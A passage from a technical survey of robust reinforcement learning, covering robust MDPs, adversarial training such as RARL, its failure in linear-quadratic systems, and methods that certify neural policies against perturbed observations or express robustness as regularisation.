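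Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, point out that these simple robust MDPs are equivalent to ordinary MDPs with a smaller discount factor, so the robust policy is only more short-sighted. At γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, for example, the effective discount factor is 0.891.

### The step that needs the exact worst case

Wang, Ho and Petrik propose an algorithm for more general sets. Like the policy gradient methods described earlier, it alternates between running an inner loop to find the worst transition model for the current policy, to within a tolerance, and taking one gradient step on the policy under that model.

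The inner loop is the demanding part, because the gradient points towards a better worst case only if the model is close to the worst one. Early rounds can use a rough solution, but the tolerance must shrink by at least a factor of γ in each round. At γ = 0.99, it falls to at most about 0.004% of its starting value after 1,000 rounds.

Wang and colleagues claim that the method finds the best policy for any compact set if the inner loop is accurate enough. As described earlier, Kitamura and colleagues refute this for non-rectangular sets, but Wang and colleagues' argument still holds for (s,a)-rectangular ones.

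The computation required also limits these methods to small tabular problems. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) restate the bound in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* as on the order of S⁴A²/ε⁴ policy updates for S states, A actions and an error of ε. With 100 states, four actions and an error of 0.1, that is about 10¹³ updates, ignoring constants. Finding the worst model by general convex optimisation takes on the order of S⁴A operations per update for an (s,a)-rectangular set and S⁴A³ for an s-rectangular one.

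For rectangular norm balls, Kumar and colleagues derive the worst model in closed form, which reduces the computation to S²A, the same as for an ordinary policy gradient. In their experiments, updates were about a hundred times faster than with earlier robust methods. They derive the formula by ignoring the requirement that probabilities be non-negative, which they acknowledge can let in absurd models and make policies too cautious.

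### What neural networks remove

These proofs apply when the algorithm can change the action probabilities in one state without affecting any other, but a network's weights affect many states at once. Suppose the agent in the left-right example has a single weight, which sets the same probability q of going left in A, B and C. With equally likely starting states, its return is (3q² − 5q + 4)/3. Always going left returns 2/3 and always going right returns 4/3, yet any small change from always going left lowers the return. The algorithm can therefore get stuck there again, even though the agent starts in every state. A larger network could set different probabilities in B and C, but in a problem too large for a table, some states must share weights.

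The inner loop also changes, because the worst-case model becomes the output of a second network, or a set of simulator parameters, which the algorithm improves by gradient steps. These steps might stop at a local optimum, and the agent then trains against a weaker adversary than the true worst case. Finally, most deep methods keep the last policy instead of an average, although the guarantee for repeated play covers only the average. One can average policies by choosing one at random at the start of each episode, but averaging their weights gives a different policy.

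### RARL and its alternating training

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, the best-known deep method. Its adversary is a second policy network that applies forces to chosen parts of a simulated robot. In the Hopper task, for example, it applies a two-dimensional force to the one-legged robot's foot. The agent receives the usual reward, and the adversary receives the negative of that reward. The two networks train in turns, each for a number of iterations while the other stays fixed.

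Pinto and colleagues reason that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force against the direction of motion. Treating errors as forces means the designer doesn't have to list every parameter that might be wrong, but a push on the foot can only roughly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. The limit on the adversary's force determines how pessimistic the training is, and a limit of zero gives ordinary training.

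Some of what the adversary learned is easy to interpret. When a cart carrying a pole was stationary and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and found that RARL's policies performed better than ordinary ones under changes in mass and friction.

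RARL seeks a saddle point of a zero-sum game but has no guarantee of reaching one. Neither side finds an exact best reply, and training may cycle as in the xy game. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can stop the agent from ever doing the task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adds that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Training against such an adversary can even make the policy less robust.

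### Where alternating training fails in a linear system

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined RARL's scheme on problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the right answer is known. In their one-dimensional example, the state x changes to

2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

where u is the agent's action and w is the adversary's. The cost per step is x² + u² − 2.0736w². The agent minimises the total and the adversary maximises it, and the last term charges the adversary for the force it uses. Each side's policy is one number, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Every step therefore multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, and the system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The saddle point is at K ≈ −5.50 and L ≈ 0.88.

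Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0. The factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. As the adversary increases L, the factor rises towards 1, which it reaches at L ≈ 2.47. The total cost grows without limit as L approaches that value, so the adversary's problem has no solution. Zhang and colleagues found that L went straight into the unstable region even with exact gradients and a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

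A better starting point does not solve the problem by itself. At K = −6.6 the adversary does have a best reply, L ≈ −2.56, but an agent that trains for long enough against this fixed reply destabilises the system too. This happens because the penalty on the adversary's force is subtracted from the objective the agent minimises. The agent can lower that objective without limit by letting the state grow, which makes the fixed adversary apply more force. Training therefore drives K towards about −2.92. Without the adversary, a controller with that K would multiply the state by 1.38 at every step.

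Zhang and colleagues prove that two conditions together repair the method:

- The starting controller must be robustly stabilising, which means that it is stable by itself and the adversary's best attack has a finite cost. In the example, this requires K between about −6.66 and −4.95, while any K between −8.22 and −3.78 is stable without an adversary.
- The agent must take only one small step at a time, after the adversary has found its best reply to the current controller.

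Every later controller is then robustly stabilising too, and the cost converges to the optimum at a rate of 1/N, where N is the number of agent steps. The game is neither convex nor concave in K and L, but under standard conditions every stationary point is a saddle point, which is a form of the property that makes tabular problems tractable.

To find a suitable start, Zhang and colleagues use the H-infinity norm from control theory. This is the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance, and with suitable scaling it must be below 1. At K = −4.6 it is about 1.33. They made small changes to K until the norm fell below 1, after which even single alternating steps converged to the saddle point. This method worked in their simulations, but they leave its theoretical guarantee to future work.

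In RARL's simulated robots, a limit on the force and a fixed episode length keep the return finite, so these failures cannot occur in exactly the same form. But training one player for too long against a frozen opponent, or starting from a policy that the adversary can easily break, could still cause trouble. There is no comparably simple test for whether a walking robot's neural controller is a safe starting point. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies the convergence of an actor-critic method, but again in a linear-quadratic case.

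### Other kinds of adversary

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions. Besides the replacement version described earlier, they propose a noisy-action robust MDP (NR-MDP), in which the environment receives (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. In both versions the adversary chooses separately in each state, so the Bellman equation of a zero-sum game still holds, and dynamic programming can solve it exactly in small problems.

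With replacement, the value of a step is a sum of one term for each player, so the order of play does not matter, but with blending it can. Suppose α = 1/2, actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is four times the square of the blended action, which equals (a + ā)². The adversary can cancel any fixed action by playing its negative, which makes the reward 0. Tossing a coin between −1 and 1 guarantees an expected reward of 1, as in the earlier game. The deep version loses the exact solution because it trains two networks by alternating gradient steps, and it often loses the benefit of randomising because it uses deterministic policies.

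Kumar and colleagues describe action robustness as equivalent to the set studied by Wang and Zou. The two have a similar form, but an action adversary can only cause next states that some action could reach. For example, an adversary that can jerk a robot's motors cannot move the robot across the room or make the floor slippery.

Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) instead look for probability distributions over policies and adversaries. The expected return is linear in each distribution, however complicated the return is as a function of the two networks' weights. The game over distributions is therefore bilinear, and under mild conditions the minimax theorem applies again. The algorithm can't store a distribution over networks exactly, so it draws samples using Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps and adds random noise to the weights.

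The theory applies to accurate samples, but drawing them can take far too long when the distribution has many separate peaks. The practical algorithm also averages the weights of recently sampled networks. If one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the averaged network might steer straight into it.

Robustness via adversary populations (RAP; Vinitsky et al., 2020) trains several adversaries at once and picks one at random for each episode. The agent still learns against a mixture of opponents, which makes it harder to overfit to one of them. But it now maximises its average return over the population rather than its worst-case return. A policy that earns 100 against four adversaries and nothing against the fifth averages 80, so it scores higher on this objective than one that earns 70 against all five. The adversaries may also all settle on similar attacks.

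M2TD3, by Tanabe and colleagues (2022), goes back to physical parameters such as mass and friction. It extends TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, by giving the critic the simulator's parameters as an extra input. The critic can then estimate how the return would change if, for example, friction were slightly lower. M2TD3 uses gradient steps on this estimate to search for the worst parameters, and trains the policy to do well under the worst ones found so far. This is close to the original max-min problem for a static adversary, and it avoids the impossible combinations in a rectangular hull.

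Like any search over physical parameters, M2TD3 loses the easy inner problem. It tracks several candidate parameters to reduce the risk of stopping at a local minimum, but it cannot eliminate it. The critic may also be wrong about parameters that the simulator has rarely used.

### A minimax equality for neural policies

Zeng and colleagues prove that a saddle-type result still holds for a certain class of neural network policies when the rewards are uncertain but the dynamics are fixed and known. If an adversary can pick any reward function from a compact convex set, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first.

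Their proof replaces concavity with a weaker property. For any two policies, it constructs a continuous path between them along which the return never falls below the lower of the two returns. The path blends the policies' action probabilities in each state, weighted by how often each policy visits that state. For tabular policies, the average reward changes linearly along this path. The same path works for every reward function, which, together with convexity on the adversary's side, is enough to apply an existing minimax theorem. The argument does not extend to the usual robust MDP, where the dynamics are uncertain, because the visit frequencies, and therefore the path, differ from one model to the next.

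One application is reward poisoning, where an attacker changes the reward function as little as possible to make a policy of the attacker's choice look best. The agent sees only the altered rewards, so it maximises its worst-case return over all the original reward functions that could have led to them. These possible original functions form a convex set, so the equality holds.

The network's first layer must have at least twice as many units as there are states, and later layers must get steadily narrower. Dividing each of Walker2d's 17 sensor readings into ten bins would give 10¹⁷ states, so the first layer would need at least 2 × 10¹⁷ units. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical for large state spaces. The number of states must also be finite, and every policy must keep returning to all of them.

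The result also concerns the value of the game and doesn't show how to find a good policy. A function can have such paths and still have bad stationary points. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a volcano-shaped function, where a path around the rim connects the highest points but the gradient is zero at the bottom of the crater.

### Parameters that no policy can handle

A max-min objective cannot distinguish between policies if the uncertainty set includes an impossible case. Suppose a car must avoid crashing under every combination of weather and initial speed. If one combination guarantees a crash, every policy has the same worst case, and the agent learns nothing from an adversary that keeps choosing this combination. For this reason, So and colleagues look for the largest set of parameters on which a policy can be safe, along with such a policy. Their policy may depend on the parameters,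 which makes the task easier than a robust MDP in which the agent does not know the true model.

Feasibility-guided exploration (FGE) assumes deterministic dynamics, so one safe run proves that a parameter is feasible, while a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor. FGE trains a classifier on a mixture of parameters already known to be feasible and results from the current policy. The ideal classifier provably never labels an infeasible parameter as feasible, but a trained network only approximates it.

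The policy trains with PPO on three sources of parameters:

- the original distribution;
- parameters that the classifier still considers infeasible, in case some can be solved;
- a rehearsal buffer of feasible parameters that were the worst found for earlier versions of the policy.

The rehearsal buffer comes from the averaging argument at the start of this section. The policy trains on all past worst cases rather than only the latest one. The proof of convergence requires a convex-concave objective and exact worst cases, but the problems that So and colleagues study may satisfy neither condition, as they acknowledge. They use the theory to explain the design and call a convergence proof for the actual method an open challenge.

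Experiments by So and colleagues support the design. They compared FGE with domain randomisation, a version of RARL whose adversary picks only the parameter at the start of each episode, and six other methods. On hard parameters, which at least one method had solved but domain randomisation had failed on in every run, they report that FGE had over 50% more coverage than the best existing method across tasks in MuJoCo. In the Hopper task, FGE came to spend about a third of its training samples on a small gap between two platforms, and eventually learned to cross it safely. It also had the highest safety rates in a lunar-lander task with camera images and nine varying parameters.

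RARL had the second-highest gain on hard parameters in three of the five main environments, but it lost the most on parameters that domain randomisation could already handle. According to So and colleagues, this was because its training was unstable. FGE's training also became unstable when they removed its rehearsal buffer in a toy task.

These figures come from three runs per method. A parameter counts as feasible only if some tested method solved it, so near-complete coverage could still leave out parameters that a better controller would solve. The results show that training on past worst cases can help a neural policy, but they do not give a lower bound on its performance.

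### When the learned adversary is too weak

Like any weak attack, a poorly trained adversary makes a policy look more robust than it is. Training against such an adversary also does little to fix the weaknesses it misses.

The linear system above shows how large the error can be. Starting from x = 1, the controller with K = −4.6 has a total cost of 36.7 without an adversary and 37.9 against one that has only reached L = 0.1. The saddle-point controller has a cost of 33.1 against the same adversary, so the two seem about equally resistant to attack. Under the best attack, the saddle-point controller's cost rises only to 34.0, while the other's is unbounded.

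An adversary may be weak because it had too few training steps, got stuck in a local optimum or could push only in harmless places. It may also have specialised against earlier versions of the policy. A fairer test is to freeze the finished policy, train new adversaries against it from several random starts and keep the most damaging one. Pinto and colleagues trained new adversaries against frozen policies, and RARL's policies held up better than ordinary ones. But these adversaries used the same kinds of force that RARL's agents had trained against, so the test did not cover other kinds of disturbance.

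## Certifying neural policies against small changes in observations

Testing a policy against individual attacks cannot rule out a more damaging one. Convex optimisation can bound the effect of all possible attacks that make only small changes to the agent's observations.

### Bounding a network over a box of inputs

Suppose each sensor reading may be off by up to ε. The possible readings form a box around the true state, and certifying the policy requires finding the lowest or highest output the network can produce in that box. The box is convex and the network's linear layers are easy to handle, so the difficulty comes from the nonlinear steps between those layers, such as relu(z) = max(z, 0). Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that finding the exact output bounds is NP-complete, which makes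 it too slow for many robots that must act in real time.

The alternative that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network one step at a time. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the interval bound for their sum is [0, 2]. But the sum equals |x|, so its true range is [0, 1]. The bound is too loose because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x. A rectangular hull is too loose for the same reason.

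This slack can grow quickly with depth. If we subtract 1/2 from the sum to centre its true range on zero, then apply the same step again, the true range shrinks to [0, 1/2] but the interval bound is still [0, 2]. If every further layer centres the true range and repeats the step, the true range after five layers is [0, 1/16], and the interval bound is 32 times too wide. Width adds slack too, since a layer that sums 64 copies of the original pair has 64 times the error of one.

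Slack comes only from units whose input could have either sign, and a larger box creates more of these units. For example, if x lies between 0.5 and 0.7, relu(−x) is always zero and the interval bound is exact.

A convex relaxation preserves more of the link between units. The graph of relu(z) has a bend, so it is not a convex set, even though relu is a convex function. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the relaxation replaces the graph with the triangle around it. The unit's output must be at least 0, at least z and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining the two ends of the graph. The relaxed problem allows all the unit values the network can produce and some it cannot, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true one. The relaxed problem is a linear programme, which a solver can handle efficiently. In the example, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These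 two bounds add up to 1, which is the true maximum.

Some relaxations are less accurate. Everett and colleagues use a faster version, Fast-Lin, which bounds each undecided unit with only two parallel lines, one above and one below. For z between −1 and 1, the lower line is z/2, which falls to −1/2 although relu is never negative. If a layer sums 64 such units with separate inputs, the lower bound is −32, but the true minimum is 0.

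In return, Fast-Lin makes the worst input easy to find. With one line on each side of every unit, the network's output is at least A·s + c for some vector A and number c. Over a box around an observation ŝ, the minimum of this linear function is

A·ŝ + c − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|,

where εᵢ is the largest error in reading i. The last term is the safety margin of the factory problem, with sensor errors in place of errors in machine hours.

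### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) to connect such bounds to the agent's return. Every state s has a set B(s) of states that the adversary may report in its place, usually a small box around s. The adversary picks ν(s) from B(s), the agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), and the environment transitions from the true state s.

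If the policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. The adversary chooses separately in each state, so the worst-case update is a contraction, as it is for a rectangular uncertainty set. But the agent can no longer choose separately in each state, because it must respond to an observation in the same way regardless of which true state produced it.

As a result, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. In an example from Zhang and colleagues with three states and γ = 0.99, the rewarded action is action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. The adversary may report any state as any other. A policy that always takes the rewarded action earns 100 without an adversary and 0 with one. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability in every state earns 50 either way. Always taking action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state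 1, and no stationary policy can do better from state 1 without earning less than 100 from state 2 or 3.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much a given policy can lose. Let D be the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all ŝ in B(s). The loss of return is then at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D,

where R is the largest absolute reward. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² appears because the attack can change the action at each of the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that matter, and each change can spoil the rewards of about as many later steps. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss can never exceed 100, but the bound is 19,802 times D. It is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.005. For a deterministic policy, D is 1 as soon as the adversary can change the action in a single state.

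The bound is more useful as a guide to training, where it suggests a penalty on changes in the policy. For PPO, whose policy draws actions from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, the penalty at each visited state is

max over ŝ in B(s) of ½(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for each of a small set of actions and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its penalty applies when some observation in the box could give another action a higher estimate. The theorem takes a maximum over all states, but training sums the penalty only over visited states, so a small penalty does not guarantee a small D.

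### Bounds from above and below

Computing the penalty means finding the worst observation in the box, which is a nonconvex problem. Zhang and colleagues first try a gradient search, with some noise added to get it started, which finds an observation that changes the policy a lot. The worst observation may change it more, so the search gives only a lower bound on the maximum. They also try a convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound. Pushing the upper bound down far enough during training must lower the true maximum too, but the lower bound may fall only because the search has stopped finding observations that change the policy much.

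A search for harmful perturbations can miss much worse ones, as the attacks in the same paper show. An ordinary PPO agent for Walker2d earned a reward of 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under an attack guided by the critic network. The paper's own stronger attack, with the same limit of 0.05 on each normalised reading, reduced the reward to 914.

The difference also appears in four Atari games, where the adversary could change every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. The table gives average scores under a 10-step gradient attack and the share of actions that the relaxation certified the adversary could not change.

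| Game | Trained with search: score | Certified | Trained with relaxation: score | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0% | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 0% | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,006 | 0% | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 | 0% | 44,732 | 47.5% |

An ordinary DQN lost every point of Pong under this attack, while the agent trained with search lost none. However, the relaxation could not certify any of the search-trained agent's actions. That agent may have a weakness that the attack missed, or the bound may be too loose for its network. Training with the relaxation tends to produce networks on which the bound is tight, which helps explain the high certified shares in the last column.

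Better certificates do not always mean better scores under attack. In the Humanoid task, which has 376 state variables, Zhang and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.075 in each normalised reading. The strongest attack reduced the ordinary PPO agent's score from 5,271 to 884. The score of the agent trained with search fell from 6,624 to 6,074, and that of the agent trained with the relaxation fell from 6,401 to 4,690. None of these scores comes with a certified return.

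### Why certified actions rarely certify an episode

If every action in a recorded run is certified, the run's score is certified too. The adversary cannot change the first action, so it cannot change the next true state, and the same holds at each later step. For the Pong agent in the table, the certified and measured scores are therefore both 21, though only for the starting conditions in the test. Zhang and colleagues note that checking every possible random start is impractical.

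A single uncertified action breaks this argument, because the adversary may then have a choice of two or more actions that lead to different states, and a certificate has to cover every branch. At BankHeist's rate of 98.4%, a run of 1,000 steps would have 16 uncertified actions. With two possible actions at each of those steps, there would be 65,536 branches. At RoadRunner's rate, there would be about 10¹⁵⁸. These counts are optimistic, because the branches pass through states that were not in the original run and may have more uncertified actions.

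With continuous actions, an attack can nearly always change the action slightly, so the certificate can only limit the size of the change. Suppose each change moves the robot's next state by up to 0.01. If the system is stable and any difference from the original run shrinks by 10% per step, the total difference never exceeds 0.1. If the difference grows by 10% per step, it can reach 11.6 after 50 steps. The certificates for the individual actions could be identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires a bound on the dynamics, which Zhang and colleagues consider hard to obtain for all but the simplest environments.

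### Choosing the action with the best certified value

Everett and colleagues' method, CARRL, uses the bounds to choose actions for an already trained DQN. Since the true state lies in a box around the observation, CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q value over that box and takes the action whose lower bound is highest. It also computes upper bounds, and the highest of these minus the chosen action's lower bound limits how much Q value the agent loses by not knowing the true state.

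In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the network had two layers of four units, and the maximum return was 200. An attack that changed each of the four readings by up to 0.075 reduced the ordinary DQN's return to 105. Under the same attack, CARRL achieved the full 200 when set to allow for errors of up to 0.1. Computing the bounds increased the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds.

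In a second task, avoiding a moving pedestrian, the network had two layers of 64 units and only the pedestrian's observed position contained errors. CARRL reduced collisions, but its reward dropped sharply once it assumed errors above about 0.2 metres. At 2 metres, the agent ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. This was partly because the bounds loosen as the box grows. In one large box, Everett and colleagues sampled Q values for one action and found a minimum of 0.3, while the certified lower bound was 0.16. However, tighter bounds from the full linear programme made little difference. For errors below 0.1, the two methods chose the same action more than 99% of the time.

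The return of 200 is a measured score. CARRL does not certify any return, because its certificate covers only the network's Q values. These may be wrong, but Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal ones. If the network's Q values are known to be within α of the optimal values everywhere, widening each bound by α makes it hold for the optimal values too.

Even exact Q values would not certify the return over a whole episode, because the optimal Q value of an action is the return from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards, with correct observations. An adversary that also falsifies later observations can push the return below all of CARRL's lower bounds.

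### Certifying the whole episode with random noise

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) argues for certifying the total reward directly, even if an attack can change some actions. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movements matter most when the ball is close and approaching. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before passing it to the policy. An attack then only shifts the mean of the distribution of possible inputs, and if the shift is small compared with σ, the new distribution largely overlaps the old one.

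The adversary adds a vector δₜ to the observation at each step t, with a budget B for the whole episode: the sum of all ‖δₜ‖² must not exceed B². It may adapt, for example by waiting until the ball is near the paddle before using its budget. The standard proof for image classifiers then fails, because later perturbations can depend on earlier noise, so the overall distribution is no longer a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues prove that the worst case is still no worse than using the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation.

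That reduces the problem to comparing two one-dimensional Gaussians whose centres are B apart. If the noisy policy reaches some target return with probability p without an attack, it still does so under any allowed attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if a pole-balancing agent earns the full 200 in 90% of runs and B = σ, the certified probability is 61%. Its expected return is then at least 122. At B = 2σ, the guarantee falls to 47.

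The formula does not depend on the network's depth or width, so smoothing avoids the slack that builds up in interval bounds. Smoothing also requires no knowledge of the dynamics. Kumar and colleagues construct an environment and a policy that attain the bound, so a tighter bound would need more information about the task. In practice, p is estimated from a finite number of test runs, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

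They tested the method on Pong, Freeway, pole balancing and Mountain Car. At least in Pong and pole balancing, the certified average return of the noisy agents was higher than the measured return of undefended agents under a practical attack. The certificates are therefore strong enough to be useful, although this comparison doesn't show how close they are to the noisy agents' actual worst case.

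The main limitation is the size of the budget. In the pole-balancing test of Everett and colleagues, the adversary could change four readings by 0.075 each at every one of 200 steps, which amounts to a budget of 0.075 × √800, or about 2.1. To certify even the 61% above against such an attack, σ would also have to be 2.1, which means 2.1 radians of noise in the pole's angle. The episode ends when the pole leans by 0.21 radians, so no policy could balance it with observations this noisy.

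Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply smoothing to single actions as well as to returns. They average a DQN's Q values over Gaussian noise and rescale them so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. If the best action then has value q₁ and the second best q₂, no perturbation shorter than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can change the choice. With values of 0.60 and 0.50, this radius is 0.13σ. With 0.51 and 0.50, it is only 0.013σ. Small gaps are common in reinforcement learning, because a single action often has little effect on the total return.

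Their simplest certificate for the return limits how fast the average return can change with the perturbation. In the example with B = σ, it guarantees only about 20, while the formula of Kumar and colleagues guarantees 122. Wu and colleagues call their bound loose and offer two alternatives. One bounds a percentile of the return. The other searches through the branches that open up when an attack can change an action. This gives an absolute lower bound, but the number of branches grows as described above. They applied the certificates to nine training methods on two Atari games, a driving task and pole balancing, and report that the bounds were often close to the returns under actual attacks.

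### Recent certificates

Work from 2026 extends these certificates to other objectives. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, bound a risk-averse measure of return,

(1/β) log E[e^(β × return)], with β < 0,

which counts variation between runs as a cost. The set of noise distributions that an adversary can produce is awkward to search, so they replace it with a larger convex set, containing every distribution within some divergence of the original noise. Convex duality then gives a lower bound, much as it did for balls around next-state distributions.

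The replacement can loosen the bound. If the set is a KL ball, for instance, the guaranteed expected return in the pole-balancing example with B = σ is about 101 instead of 122.

Li and colleagues tested their method on standard control tasks and on the problem of deciding when to replace a machine. Policies trained to be risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, especially when the adversary's budget was large. But beyond some level of risk aversion, the policies became too cautious and their certified bounds fell.

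*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how wrong the sensor model can be before a policy's value drops below a chosen threshold. The worst-case value never rises as the allowed error grows, so a simple root-finding search can locate the limit. This directly addresses performance on the whole task, but it requires a model of the system. One version of the method also requires the policy to be a finite-state controller, which has a fixed list of internal states, instead of a neural network.

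### Changes outside the certified set

A certificate for a single action holds even if the environment changes, because it depends only on the network. But the certified action may then be the wrong one, for example if the floor becomes slippery. Certificates for the return may not hold after such a change, since they rely on runs in the original environment. Everett and colleagues list changes in the dynamics among the open problems. They did find that CARRL reduced collisions with a pedestrian who was trying to hit the robot, although it had no certificate for this. Assuming errors in the pedestrian's position had the side effect of making the robot keep its distance.

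For image observations, a limit of 1/255 per pixel excludes most of the ways a camera image changes in practice. Brightening the whole image by a tenth of the pixel range, for example, exceeds the limit by a factor of about 25, but a person could still play the game easily.

Training an agent to resist tiny pixel changes could even make it more sensitive to changes that take the observation outside the box. The penalty of Zhang and colleagues compares the policy only at observations inside the box, so it does not directly limit how much the policy changes further away. The certificates cover only the same box, so they cannot show whether the agent has become more sensitive outside it.

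A designer can instead certify the larger changes that matter, such as changes in brightness and contrast. These multiply every pixel by one number and add another, so as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its range, the adjusted images form a two-dimensional convex set. The same relaxation can bound the network's output over that set.

Everett and colleagues certify a visible change of this sort in Pong, where their adversary moves the ball down by up to seven pixels. The network is a standard one for Atari games, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and it receives four images of 84 by 84 pixels. Moving the ball changes the affected pixels by far more than 1/255, but the ball has only eight possible positions, so CARRL evaluates the network once for each and finds the exact worst Q value without any relaxation. The agent's score recovered most when the shift it assumed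 was close to the real one. Both approaches require someone to list the possible changes in advance, so a certified agent could still fail under a change missing from the list.

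## Penalties that act as robustness

In the factory problem, guarding against every error of length up to ρ required only one extra term, ρ‖x‖. Some robust reinforcement learning problems simplify in the same way. The agent trains in the nominal model with a penalty subtracted from its objective, and the penalised return equals its worst-case return over a set of models. The penalty is easy to add to a deep agent because it requires neither a trained adversary nor a second simulator.

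### Uncertain rewards penalise the policy

Suppose the dynamics are known, but the vector rₛ of rewards for the actions in state s may lie anywhere within distance α of an estimate r̄ₛ. If πₛ is the vector of the policy's action probabilities in s, its expected reward πₛ·rₛ is linear in the uncertain vector. The worst case is therefore

πₛ·r̄ₛ − α‖πₛ‖.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that subtracting this penalty in every state gives exactly the policy's robust value. For other rectangular reward sets, the penalty is the largest expected loss the set allows, which is always a convex function of the policy.

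The length ‖πₛ‖ is 1 for a deterministic policy and 1/√n for one that chooses uniformly among n actions, so the penalty is smaller for policies that randomise. If two actions have estimated rewards of 1 and 0.9 and α = 0.5, always taking the first action guarantees a reward of only 0.5. The best policy takes the first action with probability 4/7 and guarantees 0.6.

In the first section, the same calculation for a single ball around the rewards of all state-action pairs together gave a penalty of α‖μ‖, where μ lists how often the policy visits each pair. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) also derives the worst reward function. For a Euclidean ball, the adversary lowers each reward in proportion to how often the policy collects it, so the penalty favours policies that spread their visits. At γ = 0.99, the discounted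 visits add up to 100. A policy that divides them equally among 100 state-action pairs loses 10α, while one that stays at a single pair loses 100α. Under the (s,a)-rectangular hull, both policies would lose 100α.

### Uncertain transitions penalise the value function

Now let the transitions be uncertain too. In state s, the adversary adds an error U(a, s′) to the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and the whole table of errors has length at most δ. The expected next-state value changes by

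Σ πₛ(a) U(a, s′) v(s′), summed over actions and next states.

This is linear in U, and the products πₛ(a)v(s′) form a table of length ‖πₛ‖‖v‖. The largest possible drop is therefore δ‖πₛ‖‖v‖. With both kinds of uncertainty, the robust update is the ordinary update for the policy minus

‖πₛ‖ (α + γδ‖v‖).

Derman, Geist and Mannor call the result a twice regularised MDP, or R² MDP, because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function.

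This penalty does not always change what the agent does. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, with the same two radii for every state-action pair, the penalty is α + γδ‖v‖ everywhere. Subtracting the same amount from every reward lowers all values equally, so in a task that never ends the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. With an s-rectangular set, the factor ‖πₛ‖ does affect the policy, because it favours randomising and states where several actions are almost equally good. Neither version depends on where an action is likely to lead, because the ball lets the adversary shift probability between any two states.

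### When the equality is exact

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, a longer version of the 2021 paper, set two limits on the transition radius. The first makes the update a contraction, and requires

δ < (1 − γ)/(γ√S),

where S is the number of states. At γ = 0.99, δ can be at most about 0.002 for a grid of 25 cells, and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for 10¹⁷ states. The dependence on S comes from the Euclidean norm and disappears if the ball uses the L1 norm, the sum of absolute errors.

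The second limit keeps the update monotone. Derman and colleagues define it as a minimum over pairs of unit vectors and say that its interpretation is unclear. It equals the smallest transition probability in the state, because the minimum occurs when each vector has a single non-zero entry. Within this radius, no error can push a probability below zero. But as with the non-rectangular ball discussed earlier, no positive radius qualifies if the nominal model gives any transition from a state zero probability.

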